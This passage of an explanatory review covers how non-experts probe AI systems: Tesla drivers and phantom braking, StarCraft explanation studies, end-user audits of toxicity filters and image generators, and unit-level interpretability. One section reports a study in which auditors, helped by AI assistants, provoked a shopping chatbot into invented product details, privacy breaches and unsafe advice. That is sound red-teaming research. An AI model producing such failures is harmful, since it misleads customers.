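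Drivers had the most difficulty with phantom braking. One suspected the shadows of overpasses. Another wondered whether an optical illusion made the front camera detect a hole in the road, but admitted that he had not worked out what set off the braking. Without a visible trigger, he could not turn his idea into a rule about when to take over. A driver who knew only that the car sometimes braked hard could still decide not to use the software on snow, because he knew what happens when a car brakes sharply on a slippery road.

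Perry and Ammari describe many of the theories as technically inaccurate, but they had no access to the cars' software either and tested none of the theories. Some can be faulted from general knowledge of machine learning. The Polestar driver reasoned that a machine-learning device "needs constant input to be able to adjust". Such systems need a lot of data during training, but that does not mean a finished one will falter on an empty road. An AI expert could have told him that, but would still have needed the car's logs to find out what had happened in Montana.

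Only one of the 16 drivers could share her car's data with the researchers. She lived in California, where state privacy rules gave her the right to request it from Tesla, and she had not looked at it before they asked. Whenever another driver's car jerked at the gravel road to his house, he pressed a button that sent Tesla a short recording. Eventually an update fixed the problem. He thought his recordings had helped, but Tesla had never told him what the button sent or what became of it.

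Drivers can run some tests themselves. Mamun and Mueller (2024), in *Exploring Learning Paths*, interviewed ten experienced users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, who said that Tesla had given them little more than a brief walkthrough or the notes that came with a new version. One went out at about two in the morning, when there would be no traffic, to test an intersection where the car had left its lane and headed for a concrete divider. Repeating the drive can show whether the fault comes back, and repeating it in daylight or at a lower speed might begin to narrow down the cause. Few people should attempt such a test, and the next software update can make the result obsolete.

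Other interviewees used forums to look up a problem they had just had and see how people had dealt with it. This fits poorly with Perry and Ammari's claim that none of their drivers knew whether others were having similar trouble. One of their participants said she had read about the software switching itself off just before an accident "for a lot of people". Although owners can easily find one another, they cannot find out how many cars passed under the same bridge without braking. Tesla may be able to work that out from the data its cars send back.

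### What a safety agency can add

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects complaints from vehicle owners and investigates possible defects. It can legally require a manufacturer to hand over records, which forum members cannot do. By May 2022, more than 750 owners had complained to US safety officials about problems with their Teslas, including phantom braking. A complaint may lead someone to examine the data much later, but the researchers who studied the forums pointed out that complaints rarely bring the owner direct feedback and that other drivers cannot easily look them up. A forum post may warn the next driver within the hour.

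In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how well FSD coped with reduced visibility in 2.4 million Teslas, after three reported collisions and a fatal crash, according to Digital Trends' *Tesla posts exaggerate self-driving capacity, safety regulators say*. One driver whom Perry and Ammari interviewed had noticed that her car did badly in fog and blamed its reliance on light. Her description of what the car did was reasonable, and the cause she gave was plausible. But the cameras might have missed an obstacle, the software might have dismissed one that the cameras picked up, or it might have recognised the poor visibility and warned the driver too late. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator needs the camera images from the moments before a crash and a record of what the software detected, what it did and when it alerted the driver.

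Public accounts by people outside the company can also help start an investigation. When NHTSA opened another inquiry into FSD in 2025, a preliminary evaluation numbered PE25012, it cited three press articles, including a MotorTrend review based on a year with a Model Y and a Forbes writer's account of a test drive that went badly. The agency calls the articles' contents "allegations". A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation, when such accounts give investigators something to look into but do not yet count as findings.

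In a May 2024 email, made public that November, NHTSA warned Tesla that the company's social media posts and website gave a false impression of what FSD could do. An owner who has seen such claims may expect too much of the software, and may first learn otherwise from other owners' complaints.

An official process such as a recall can change the software as well as explain it. Tesla recalled cars over FSD in February 2023, and Hetzner (2023) reported in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech* that the businessman behind the advertisement took this as an admission of flaws. A recall that changes the software can also make drivers' earlier warnings out of date. A driver who reads in an old post that FSD goes straight on from turning lanes cannot know whether it still does unless another driver has checked the version now in the car.

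## Explaining an agent that plays a strategy game

A bad decision in a strategy game may look harmless at the time and lose the match ten minutes later, whereas a Tesla owner can usually tell immediately that the car has crossed the centre line. To explain the defeat, a person has to connect moments that are far apart. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at Oregon State University published a series of studies on how people without AI training cope with this. Most of the studies used StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies, all at the same time rather than in turns. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing.

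### How professional commentators explain a match

Large StarCraft tournaments have commentators, called shoutcasters, who explain each match as it happens. They are experts in the game but cannot observe the players' reasoning, much like someone judging an AI agent (a program that chooses actions) from its behaviour. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2018) studied 16 shoutcasters across ten professional games between human players, hoping to learn how software should explain AI agents.

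The commentators nearly always kept a list on screen of what each player was building. When two armies approached each other, the commentators often opened a second list, of the units each side already had, and after a fight they sometimes checked the losses. They could see the whole map, but 36 times they switched to one player's restricted view, usually to judge what that player had learned by scouting. This is a sensible way to narrow down the reasons for a player's actions, because a player cannot react to an army he hasn't seen.

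The researchers sorted 1,024 explanations by the questions they answered, using Lim and Dey's types plus one for judgements of quality. An explanation could belong to more than one type.

| Question answered | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should one play? | 233 |
| How good was that move? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

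Fewer than 3 per cent of the explanations said why a player had done something. This surprised the researchers, because about 19 per cent of the people in Lim and Dey's work had asked for a why-explanation, although that figure counts people who asked rather than explanations given. They suggest that a knowledgeable audience is rarely surprised and so seldom needs reasons. They also point out that giving a reason takes time, because the speaker has to connect a past event to the present while the game continues. One pair of commentators missed the destruction of an entire base because they were watching a fight elsewhere, even though they had not stopped to give reasons.

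The commentators mostly implied causes rather than stating them. One praised a player for going around the edges of the map, since he could not win head-on. Another gave the general rule that with four enemy units across the map, you need more cheap fighters, which leaves you with fewer workers. He thereby explained why this player had so few workers without claiming to know what the player was thinking. Commentators could even indicate which strategy a player had chosen by saying "very fast" before a building's name.

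These shortcuts work if the player follows the same principles of good play as the commentator, which is a fair assumption about a human professional. An AI agent might have few workers for a different reason. Dodge and colleagues classified the explanations but did not check them with the players, so the study shows how domain experts talk about causes but not how often they are right.

### Important events that experienced players missed

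In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2018) asked 20 students to examine a recording of a 16-minute StarCraft match and write down the events that were critical to the outcome. The students had played StarCraft for at least ten hours and did not study computer science. They worked in pairs and, unlike commentators on a live match, could pause, rewind and search the recording. The researchers told them that one of the players was an AI agent, although both were human professionals.

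The pairs asked 202 questions aloud, of which 148 were what-questions and only 21 were why or why-not questions. Two pairs asked more than two-thirds of the questions, but the share of what-questions is the same without them. About half of the why-questions followed a surprise, such as one player leaving a large army in a corner.

Most pairs thought that opening a new base was critical, because a player with more bases can build a larger army. The recording's log listed eight new bases, so the researchers could check the pairs' notes against it. Only one pair noted all eight, and seven pairs missed at least one they would probably have wanted to include. In nine cases the researchers could identify what had distracted the pair, and in eight of those it was a fight or the prospect of one. Some pairs missed a base that appeared 90 seconds into the match, when there were just 13 objects in the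 game, so a crowded map doesn't explain every miss. The pairs also almost completely stopped noting scouting once the fighting began, although the players continued to scout.

Some of these gaps may be deliberate, since a pair could see a new base and decide it was not worth writing down. The researchers inferred which omissions were mistakes from what the same pair had noted earlier and later. Extra time did not reliably help. The pair that found all eight bases took 55 minutes, but another pair took 61 minutes and noted six.

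The Tesla owners and the students who wrote about an image classifier were good at what-questions, but they usually started from something odd they had already noticed. In a long game, people first have to notice the event they need to explain. Someone who misses the third base may later attribute a player's large army to clever tactics, when the real reason is that the player had more money.

### Showing what an agent expects to gain

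The next experiment used a real agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a much simpler game in which the agent repeatedly had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

The agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, here points. From these rewards, the program learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, with distant rewards counting for less. After training, it picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimates show which action the agent ranks highest and by how much, but not why.

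Reward decomposition splits the number by type of reward. The agent learns a separate estimate for each type, and the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The screen then shows each part as a bar. Anderson and colleagues used six types of reward, but this invented example uses only four. Suppose the agent can attack either a small, damaged enemy fort or a large, undamaged one.

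| Future points the agent expects from | Attacking the small fort | Attacking the large fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | 30 | 70 |
| Destroying enemy forts | 100 | 60 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −20 | −15 |
| Damage to towns and cities | −60 | −25 |
| Total | 50 | 90 |

The agent attacks the large fort. The bars show that it had accounted for the easy kill at the weak, small fort, which a player might think it had overlooked. It predicted that attacking the small fort would earn 40 more points from destroying forts but 40 fewer from damaging them, so the two cancel out. The 40-point difference between the totals comes from losses on the agent's own side, including 35 points from towns and cities.

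A saliency map can help identify what on the game map makes the agent expect so much damage to towns, which the bars do not show. In this version, the program changes one property of one object, such as its health or whether it is friendly, then recalculates a bar and colours the object according to how much the bar moved. For example, an enemy tank would be bright if removing it changed the bar from −60 to −10, while a fort would stay dark if making it bigger only changed the bar to −58.

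### Better descriptions without better predictions

Anderson and colleagues tested the displays on 124 participants at the university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Most were experienced players of strategy games. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the agent's moves and the score. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw its choice, along with any explanation their group received.

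At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the answers to measure each person's mental model. Four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, were worth 25 per cent each. The researchers added small bonuses for finer points and made small deductions for errors.

Only people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, to everyone who had not, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). But the first comparison counts people who saw both displays among those who saw reward bars, so it cannot show that the bars are enough by themselves.

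Some of the improvement may also have come from the wording of the tutorial, where the researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of the score it would receive. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. That answer was worth a quarter of the marks, and someone could have earned them by repeating the tutorial.

More impressively, eight participants noticed what the researchers called paranoia. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy and would hit a friend only if it had no alternative. All eight had seen reward bars, which made this expectation visible. One thought the agent was afraid of a future map with only friendly forts.

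The researchers traced the paranoia to the way the agent had learned. During training it made some moves at random, to discover options it would otherwise never try, and some of these moves hit friends. Its learning algorithm, SARSA, estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the random moves will continue. By the end of training, one move in ten was random. Suppose that half the objects on every map were friendly and that the agent lost 100 points for hitting one. Each future move would then have a 1-in-20 chance of losing 100 points, an average loss of 5. In this agent's estimates, each later move counts for 90 per cent of the one before, so the expected loss over a long game would be 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 45 points. This would lower the estimated value of every action, including harmless ones. The estimates did not change when the random moves stopped after training.

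The eight participants correctly described a fault they could see in the bars. The fault came from a training procedure they had never seen, and to recognise the cause they would also have needed to know how SARSA treats random moves. The participant who wrote about a map full of friendly forts made a reasonable guess but had no way to test it.

No group got better at predicting the agent during the session, and the best display varied by decision. On some counterintuitive decisions, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. On three others, the people with both displays did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both displays tried to consider everything they had seen. They also ran out of time 17 times,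 compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that different situations call for different explanations. They may be right, but they drew this conclusion after seeing the results, and a user facing a new decision would not know which display to trust. For someone who has to decide when to take over from an agent, the lack of any general gain in prediction matters more than the better descriptions.

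### A review procedure borrowed from the army

Since people were missing important events and getting lost in explanations, the Oregon State group tried giving them a procedure. The US Army devised the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises, and hospitals and fire services have since adapted it. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, turned it into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), in which a facilitator leads one person, the assessor, through seven steps:

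1. The facilitator explains the game and how the evaluation will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and says what actually happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened, then studies the agent's own explanation and answers the question again.
6. The assessor says what the agent should have done differently and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.
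7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for the rest of the game, the assessor looks back over the whole session.

Mai and colleagues tried this with 11 students who had taken no classes in AI or machine learning. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II in which each side sends troops along two lanes to destroy the other's bases. To choose a move, it predicted what the opponent might do and the state of the game two rounds ahead, then estimated its chance of winning from there. Students saw part of this search as a tree showing the moves the agent rated highest, the opponent's likely replies and the predicted results.

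Most of the students said the questions kept their thinking organised, although some found them repetitive. The questions also affected what they talked about. Of the 107 why-answers the researchers identified, 87 came in reply to the two why-questions in step 5. Nobody had asked the commentators or the StarCraft players for reasons, and they had rarely discussed them.

Not all of these reasons were sound. Several students were certain that the agent had a long-term plan, and one described "a whole game plan from the beginning". The explanation could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead. A human player who built up one lane from the start would probably have had a plan, so the students seem to have treated the agent as a person, as Mueller found people do with image classifiers.

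Students could also compare the predicted state of the game with what happened next. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues later reported that participants used explanations of this kind to prove the agent's predictions wrong. The comparison gives a non-expert something definite to test, but it only works for agents that explicitly predict future states, and finding a wrong prediction does not show why the agent made it.

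### Whether the procedure helps people find faults

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment with 65 experienced strategy gamers who had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They all watched the same agent lose a two-lane game and looked for problems in its search tree. About half followed the AAR/AI process, and the others had the same explanation but could look for problems however they liked.

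The tree contained ten known bugs. The researchers had found them in the agent's behaviour and exaggerated any that were too small to notice. Five were errors in predicting the next state of the game. In one, the agent predicted that a single building would produce two soldiers of a certain type in a round, when it can produce only one. The other five were errors in predicting who would win. In one, the agent estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent if it bought one soldier, but 0.1 per cent if it bought two of the same kind.

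| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and each of the ten bugs was found by more people in the AAR/AI group. Khanna and colleagues write that this group was almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. The average share of bugs found was about three times as high in the AAR/AI group.

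Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and most of the problems they reported were not on the list of ten. The second result may understate how well they did, because the researchers had told them in the tutorial, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." Someone who reported a foolish purchase was following that instruction, even if the purchase matched none of the listed bugs.

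It is also unclear which part of the procedure helped. The AAR/AI group had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, answered extra questions about each problem and could label it. Working through the tree row by row might account for much of the improvement, in which case a simple checklist could do nearly as well.

### What a procedure can replace

AAR/AI gives a beginner some of the habits of an experienced investigator. Assessors commit to a prediction before they see the result, separate what happened from why it happened, and stop at fixed points even when a battle is more interesting. This should help with the lapses of attention that Penney and colleagues saw. However, Khanna and colleagues had participants examine two moments chosen because they contained bugs. In practice, somebody would have to find such moments in a long game, which the StarCraft players had trouble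 doing.

People using the procedure also needed the search tree to see that the agent expected two soldiers from one building, and had to know the game's rules to recognise that this was impossible. *How Far Are We?* (2023) adapted the steps so that people learning software engineering with generative AI could assess the AI's faults, although a learner may not know enough programming to recognise a wrong answer.

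Participants who found a bug had located it in the tree, which helps people decide when to distrust the agent. But explaining or repairing the bug would require somebody to examine how the agent had learned.

Non-experts can watch an agent learn, at least in a simple setting. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people recruited online watched six videos of learning "robots", including one crossing an eight-by-eight grid. This study aimed to confirm and refine four themes that a smaller first experiment had found in observers' inferences about the learning process. Such videos might have shown Anderson's participants that their agent had stopped hitting its friends. Many viewers would probably conclude that it had learned to be careful. They would be right about its behaviour, but the videos would not show that its estimates still included the harm from random moves it no longer made.

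## Ordinary users who audited content filters and image generators

Khanna and colleagues had listed ten bugs in advance, so they could count how many the strategy gamers found. People who audit an AI system, which means testing it systematically for errors, bias or harm, rarely have such a list and must first guess what might be wrong. Most auditors have been specialists. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and found racial bias (Stanford HAI, *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits*, 2022).

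Specialists can test only what they think of, and they may never encounter the harm a system does to other people. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, therefore proposed that users without technical training lead audits. They tried this on Perspective API, a content filter that scores how toxic text is. Publishers such as The New York Times and El País used it, and a publisher could have it reject comments automatically or pass them to a human moderator.

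An audit of this filter has no agreed set of correct answers, because people disagree about which comments are toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, which drew on ratings by 17,280 people, found that when Perspective rated content 90 per cent likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Lam and colleagues therefore took each auditor's own opinion as the standard and looked for comments where Perspective's rating differed from it. An auditor would normally have to rate thousands of comments to find a pattern this way, but the team's web tool, IndieLabel, predicts most of those ratings.

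### How twenty ratings become thousands

The auditor starts by rating about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the filter's threshold for flagging a comment, because a small difference of opinion matters most there.

IndieLabel then compares these ratings with those of people who rated comments for the filter's training data. It uses collaborative filtering, the method shops and film services use for recommendations. The method assumes that people who agreed with you before will probably agree with you again. It needs each past rater's answers kept separate, since an average would hide who agreed with whom. The tool takes about 30 seconds to train a small model on the auditor's ratings, and the model then predicts how she would rate thousands of other comments.

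The example below is a simplified version of IndieLabel's model, with two past raters and invented numbers. Ratings run from 0 to 4.

| Comment | Auditor | Rater P | Rater Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Rater P differs from the auditor by an average of 0.5 points and rater Q by 2. If each rater's weight is one divided by that difference, P gets a weight of 2 and Q a weight of 0.5, so P's opinion counts for 80 per cent of each prediction. For comments that the auditor has not seen, this gives:

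| New comment | Rater P | Rater Q | Prediction for the auditor | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends greet each other with a reclaimed slur | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| A hint that immigrants carry disease, politely worded | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| A direct threat | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Suppose the filter flags anything scoring 2 or more. By this auditor's standards, it would wrongly flag the greeting and wrongly pass the hint about disease, but handle the threat correctly.

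Next, the auditor chooses a topic from a menu or makes her own by listing words. IndieLabel shows a bar chart of how many comments on that topic fall at each level of toxicity, and highlights those where the filter's rating differs from her predicted opinion. She opens some of these comments, selects the ones that support her case and writes notes for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

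The histogram gives her more information than a handful of complaints would, because it shows how many comments on a topic may be affected. But its counts rely on predictions of what she would accept. Suppose it shows 90 comments that the filter flags and the tool predicts she would accept. If she reads 20 of them at random and would accept only 16, the true number is probably closer to 72. The tool may also have missed other comments on which she and the filter disagree. If she picks only the most convincing examples for her report, the developer cannot use them to correct the count of 90.

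### What the 17 participants found

Lam and colleagues had 17 non-technical people audit Perspective with the tool. The participants independently found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits. Those audits had found, for example, that the filter gave higher toxicity scores to text that mentioned racial or gender identities or used phrases associated with African American English, as Lam, Pan and colleagues describe in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. A filter with this fault can silence the people it is supposed to protect.

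The participants also raised problems that earlier audits had rarely reported. Perspective missed veiled hate, which spreads a stigma without an obvious insult, and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. According to Stanford HAI, participants also found that it flagged too much discussion of sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

These results show that lay auditors can add to what experts have found, though the comparison was not controlled. The earlier experts used other methods, and Lam and colleagues did not give experts the same tool and half-hour. Experts who could browse disagreements by topic might also have found the reclaimed slurs.

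The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community at all. Training in machine learning would not settle that disagreement. The developer has to decide which standard the filter should apply, and asking one representative of each group may not be enough. In the study with 17,280 raters, adjusting the filter's threshold for each individual raised accuracy by 86 per cent, but adjusting it for each demographic group raised it by only 22 per cent, which suggests that people in the same group disagreed a good deal.

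The audits also didn't show why Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs. The people who labelled the training comments may have come from outside the communities concerned and mistaken friendly uses for abuse, in which case labels from community members should help. Dorn and colleagues reported in 2024 that even with more reliable labels, models still had trouble telling the different uses of a slur apart. Part of the fault may therefore lie in how the models handle context, which users could not have shown by collecting more examples.

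### Why users notice what specialists miss

Someone who hears a reclaimed slur every day is an expert on how people use it, and Perspective's developers may not be. Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, point out that expert audits can fail when auditors lack the cultural knowledge or lived experience to recognise a harm or know where to look for it. *Beyond Bias Detection* similarly argues for involving citizens in audits of public-sector AI, since they know what their community needs and would consider fair.

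So a developer can't get the same benefit by recruiting just anyone without AI training. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study in which researchers and educators in Hawai'i designed auditing tools together, notes that companies usually recruit lay auditors from crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. It adds that this may not produce the best audits. For example, a crowdworker in Ohio may be no better than an engineer in California at noticing that a system has gotten Hawaiian history wrong.

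### Audits that begin with a surprise

Most users who find a fault do so during ordinary use, not as part of an organised audit. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses its title to describe how people detect, understand and question harmful behaviour in systems they use in daily life. Drawing on several real cases, the paper argues that users can find harms that organised audits miss, regardless of how much they know about the underlying algorithm.

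A well-known case is Twitter's image-cropping software, which selected the part of a large picture to show in the preview. In 2020, a student posted pictures to illustrate a problem with other software, and Twitter repeatedly cropped the previews to show the white faces. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that Twitter had already carried out its own bias audit. Other users tested the cropping and found that it tended to favour white faces and women. In 2021, Twitter ran a "bias bounty", a contest for finding harmful biases in the same algorithm, and some of the successful entries came from people with no expertise in machine learning.

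Like the Tesla owners' posts, this audit began when somebody happened to notice something odd. But anyone with two photographs could repeat this test within a minute, without risking a crash, and people could build on one another's results. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examines how users divide this work, and notes that such audits have led large technology companies to change or withdraw algorithms and lawmakers to propose new policies.

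A public collection of examples can still mislead. Suppose a program chose between two faces at random, and 1,000 people each tried it on four pictures. About 60 of them would see the white face chosen all four times by chance. If only those 60 posted their results, the program would look badly biased. To rule this out, somebody has to choose the pictures in advance, swap the positions of the faces and count every result, including the unremarkable ones. A striking set of examples is a good reason to run that test.

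General claims also need a suitable comparison. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* describes an audit of the hiring platforms used by 15 large employers of hourly workers. Because the audit compared many systems, it could identify obstacles that job-seekers commonly faced. Bad experiences with one platform would have shown only that the platform could cause such obstacles.

Examples also don't establish the cause, just as they didn't with the mushroom app. The cropping tool might have recognised white faces better or selected bright areas.

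Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, has a different objection. It argues that end-user audits and bounty contests shift the burden of auditing onto individuals, who may lack the technical knowledge to investigate what happened to them and build a case. This is a fair criticism of bounties that require people to submit a finished analysis. IndieLabel reduces the burden by doing the statistics, but people still have to spend time finding faults in someone else's product, and for a toxicity filter that means reading a lot of abuse.

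### Image generators and young auditors

An image generator makes a new picture from each written request, so two people rarely see the same one, and a user may not realise that an odd result is part of a pattern. Even so, *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) notes that users often discover harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors miss.

WeAudit, a platform that AI practitioners and users helped to design, organises this work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, describe its six activities as exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. For example, a woman from a family in which brides wear red might explore by asking an image generator for pictures of a wedding. When she inspects them, she sees that every bride is in white. She reflects on whether this matters, perhaps because she was making invitations for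 her cousin, and reports it. Other users discuss the report and help to verify it. If 48 of the next 50 brides also wear white, she has good evidence that the generator usually responds to that request with brides in white.

She could learn much less about the cause. Most of the wedding pictures in the training data may show white dresses. Some companies also use another program to rewrite requests before they reach the image generator, and that program might have added "white". The picture looks the same either way. Someone with access to the company's logs could check the rewritten request in seconds.

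In a several-week field study, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Practitioners considered the reports actionable and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations. This is encouraging, but practitioners who call a report actionable may still not change a product because of it.

A workshop with teenagers came closer to comparing lay and expert auditors directly. The teenagers audited the generative model behind TikTok's filters, which alter how people look, and recorded the inputs and outputs of 1,200 tests in a shared spreadsheet. They chose inputs that reflected how race and gender affected people in their own communities. They also looked for age bias, which professional audits rarely cover. Researchers with auditing experience then checked the findings. The researchers' counts of changes in apparent race, gender and age differed slightly from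 the teenagers', but both groups reached similar conclusions.

This supports a stronger claim than the audits of Perspective do, because the teenagers and experts examined the same model and the teenagers had to judge the outputs themselves. It shows that teenagers can carry out a systematic audit in a workshop adults designed to support them, but not what they would do alone. It also doesn't show which biases the experts would have looked for, because they were checking the teenagers' work.

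Lay auditors can also be too trusting. In another workshop, people audited search systems whose results researchers had manipulated. One system used a neural network to rank pages and gave convincing results. Participants came to trust it, looked less critically, and missed some of the manipulations. They repeatedly asked to see more of the system, including the documents it searched and how it ranked them, and said they needed this to audit it properly. Users are good at noticing results that offend or puzzle them, but a manipulated ranking may do neither.

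### What developers need from a report

Generative systems accept almost any input, so even a large group of volunteers can try only a tiny fraction of what people might ask. Park and colleagues tested whether AI helpers could make auditors more productive. They had 71 auditors try to provoke failures in a conversational shopping assistant, both with and without the helpers. The failures included invented product details, privacy breaches, unsafe advice and unwarranted confidence, such as assuring a customer that a charger works with a laptop without checking the wattage.

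One helper suggested what to say to the assistant, a second pointed out possible failures in its replies, and a third drafted the report. The auditors could edit or reject any of this and made the final decisions. With the helpers, the auditors' average success rate in provoking failures rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and each auditor tried a wider range of approaches. However, the suggestions sometimes narrowed what auditors tried next, and they often accepted the second helper's verdicts and the third's drafts with few changes.

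Accepting a correct draft isn't a mistake, but it weakens the case for involving a person at all, which is that people recognise harms that a program misses. The helpers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the shopping assistant on Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared some blind spots. Park and colleagues warn that automated testers might reproduce the blind spots of the models they test.

The two success rates also show that a count of failures means little without details of how people looked for them. The same assistant failed more than three times as often when auditors had help. Neither rate measures how often it would fail ordinary shoppers, who are trying to buy something rather than make it fail.

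The team then showed the audit records to four practitioners who work on responsible AI and asked what they would need before acting on them. Besides a summary of failures, they needed to know which situations the auditors had covered and how they had reached each finding. They also needed to be able to repeat a successful attack after changing the system, to see whether the change had worked. Since AI helpers had influenced the findings, the practitioners wanted someone to evaluate the helpers as well.

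The dashboard in the study met some of these needs. It grouped the results by type of failure, type of product and the auditor's approach. It also included the attempts that produced no failure, so a practitioner could compare the number of failures with the number of tests. If an auditor disagreed with the AI helper about whether a reply was a failure, the dashboard showed both answers.

Measuring how often a system fails in normal use requires a record of that use. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that records a community's everyday interactions with language models, along with what people were trying to do and how well they thought it went. Because the records include successes, researchers can compare failure rates across kinds of task. The rates would depend on who took part and would leave out failures that users did not notice. For example, a customer told that a charger suits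 his laptop might report a success and find out a week later that it doesn't.

Specialists had a large part in most of these audits, even those that ordinary users led.

| System | What the auditors did | What specialists did |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, with IndieLabel | Rated comments, chose topics, selected evidence, wrote reports | Built the tool, obtained other people's ratings, designed the prediction method |
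| Twitter's image cropping | Noticed the pattern, repeated the test, published examples | Tested for bias before release and found none, later ran a bounty |
| Image generators, with WeAudit | Wrote requests, judged pictures, reported and discussed problems | Helped design the platform, assessed the reports |
| TikTok's filters | Chose inputs, ran and recorded tests, drew conclusions | Designed the workshop, checked the findings |
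| Shopping assistant | Chose what to say, judged replies, approved reports | Defined the types of failure, built the AI helpers, reviewed the records |

A developer who can reproduce a failure may still struggle to find its cause. The shopping assistant might recommend the wrong charger because a seller had listed the wrong wattage or because the model had made the figure up. Park and colleagues had also instructed it to give a recommendation in three to five sentences, which leaves little room to express doubt. A developer could change that instruction and run the auditor's conversation again. The auditor cannot see or change the instruction, and could only ask the assistant to be more careful and see whether the answer improved.

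## Describing what single units inside a neural network respond to

The volunteers who audited the shopping assistant could read its replies but not the calculations behind them. A neural network does those calculations in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation. If one neuron in the mushroom app had a high activation for nearly every picture containing bark and a low one for other pictures, the engineers would have a clue to why the app mislabels a chanterelle beside a log.

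A feature is a property that a network picks up in this way, such as bark. Image networks often apply the same neuron to every patch of a picture, which produces a grid of activations called a feature map. "Unit" can mean either a neuron or a feature map.

People who know nothing about neural networks may be able to describe what a single unit responds to, as long as someone with access to the network runs the inputs through it and shows them the unit's activations.

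### Predicting which picture activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit very strongly and pictures that activated it very weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs also activated it strongly.

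The example pictures were photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others. The synthetic images were made by feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the unit's activation. The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. With no examples, they did little better than guessing (50 per cent). The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better.

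A second experiment, with 23 participants, compared lay people with experts, who were familiar with feature visualisation or at least with this type of network. The researchers expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs. Unlike the studies of tool pictures, cars and strategy games, this one gave AI experts and non-experts the same task and access.

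With only 23 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants only had to match pictures, not name what the pictures had in common or explain how the unit had come to respond to it, so the experts had little chance to use their training. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and did not know how the participants had done it.

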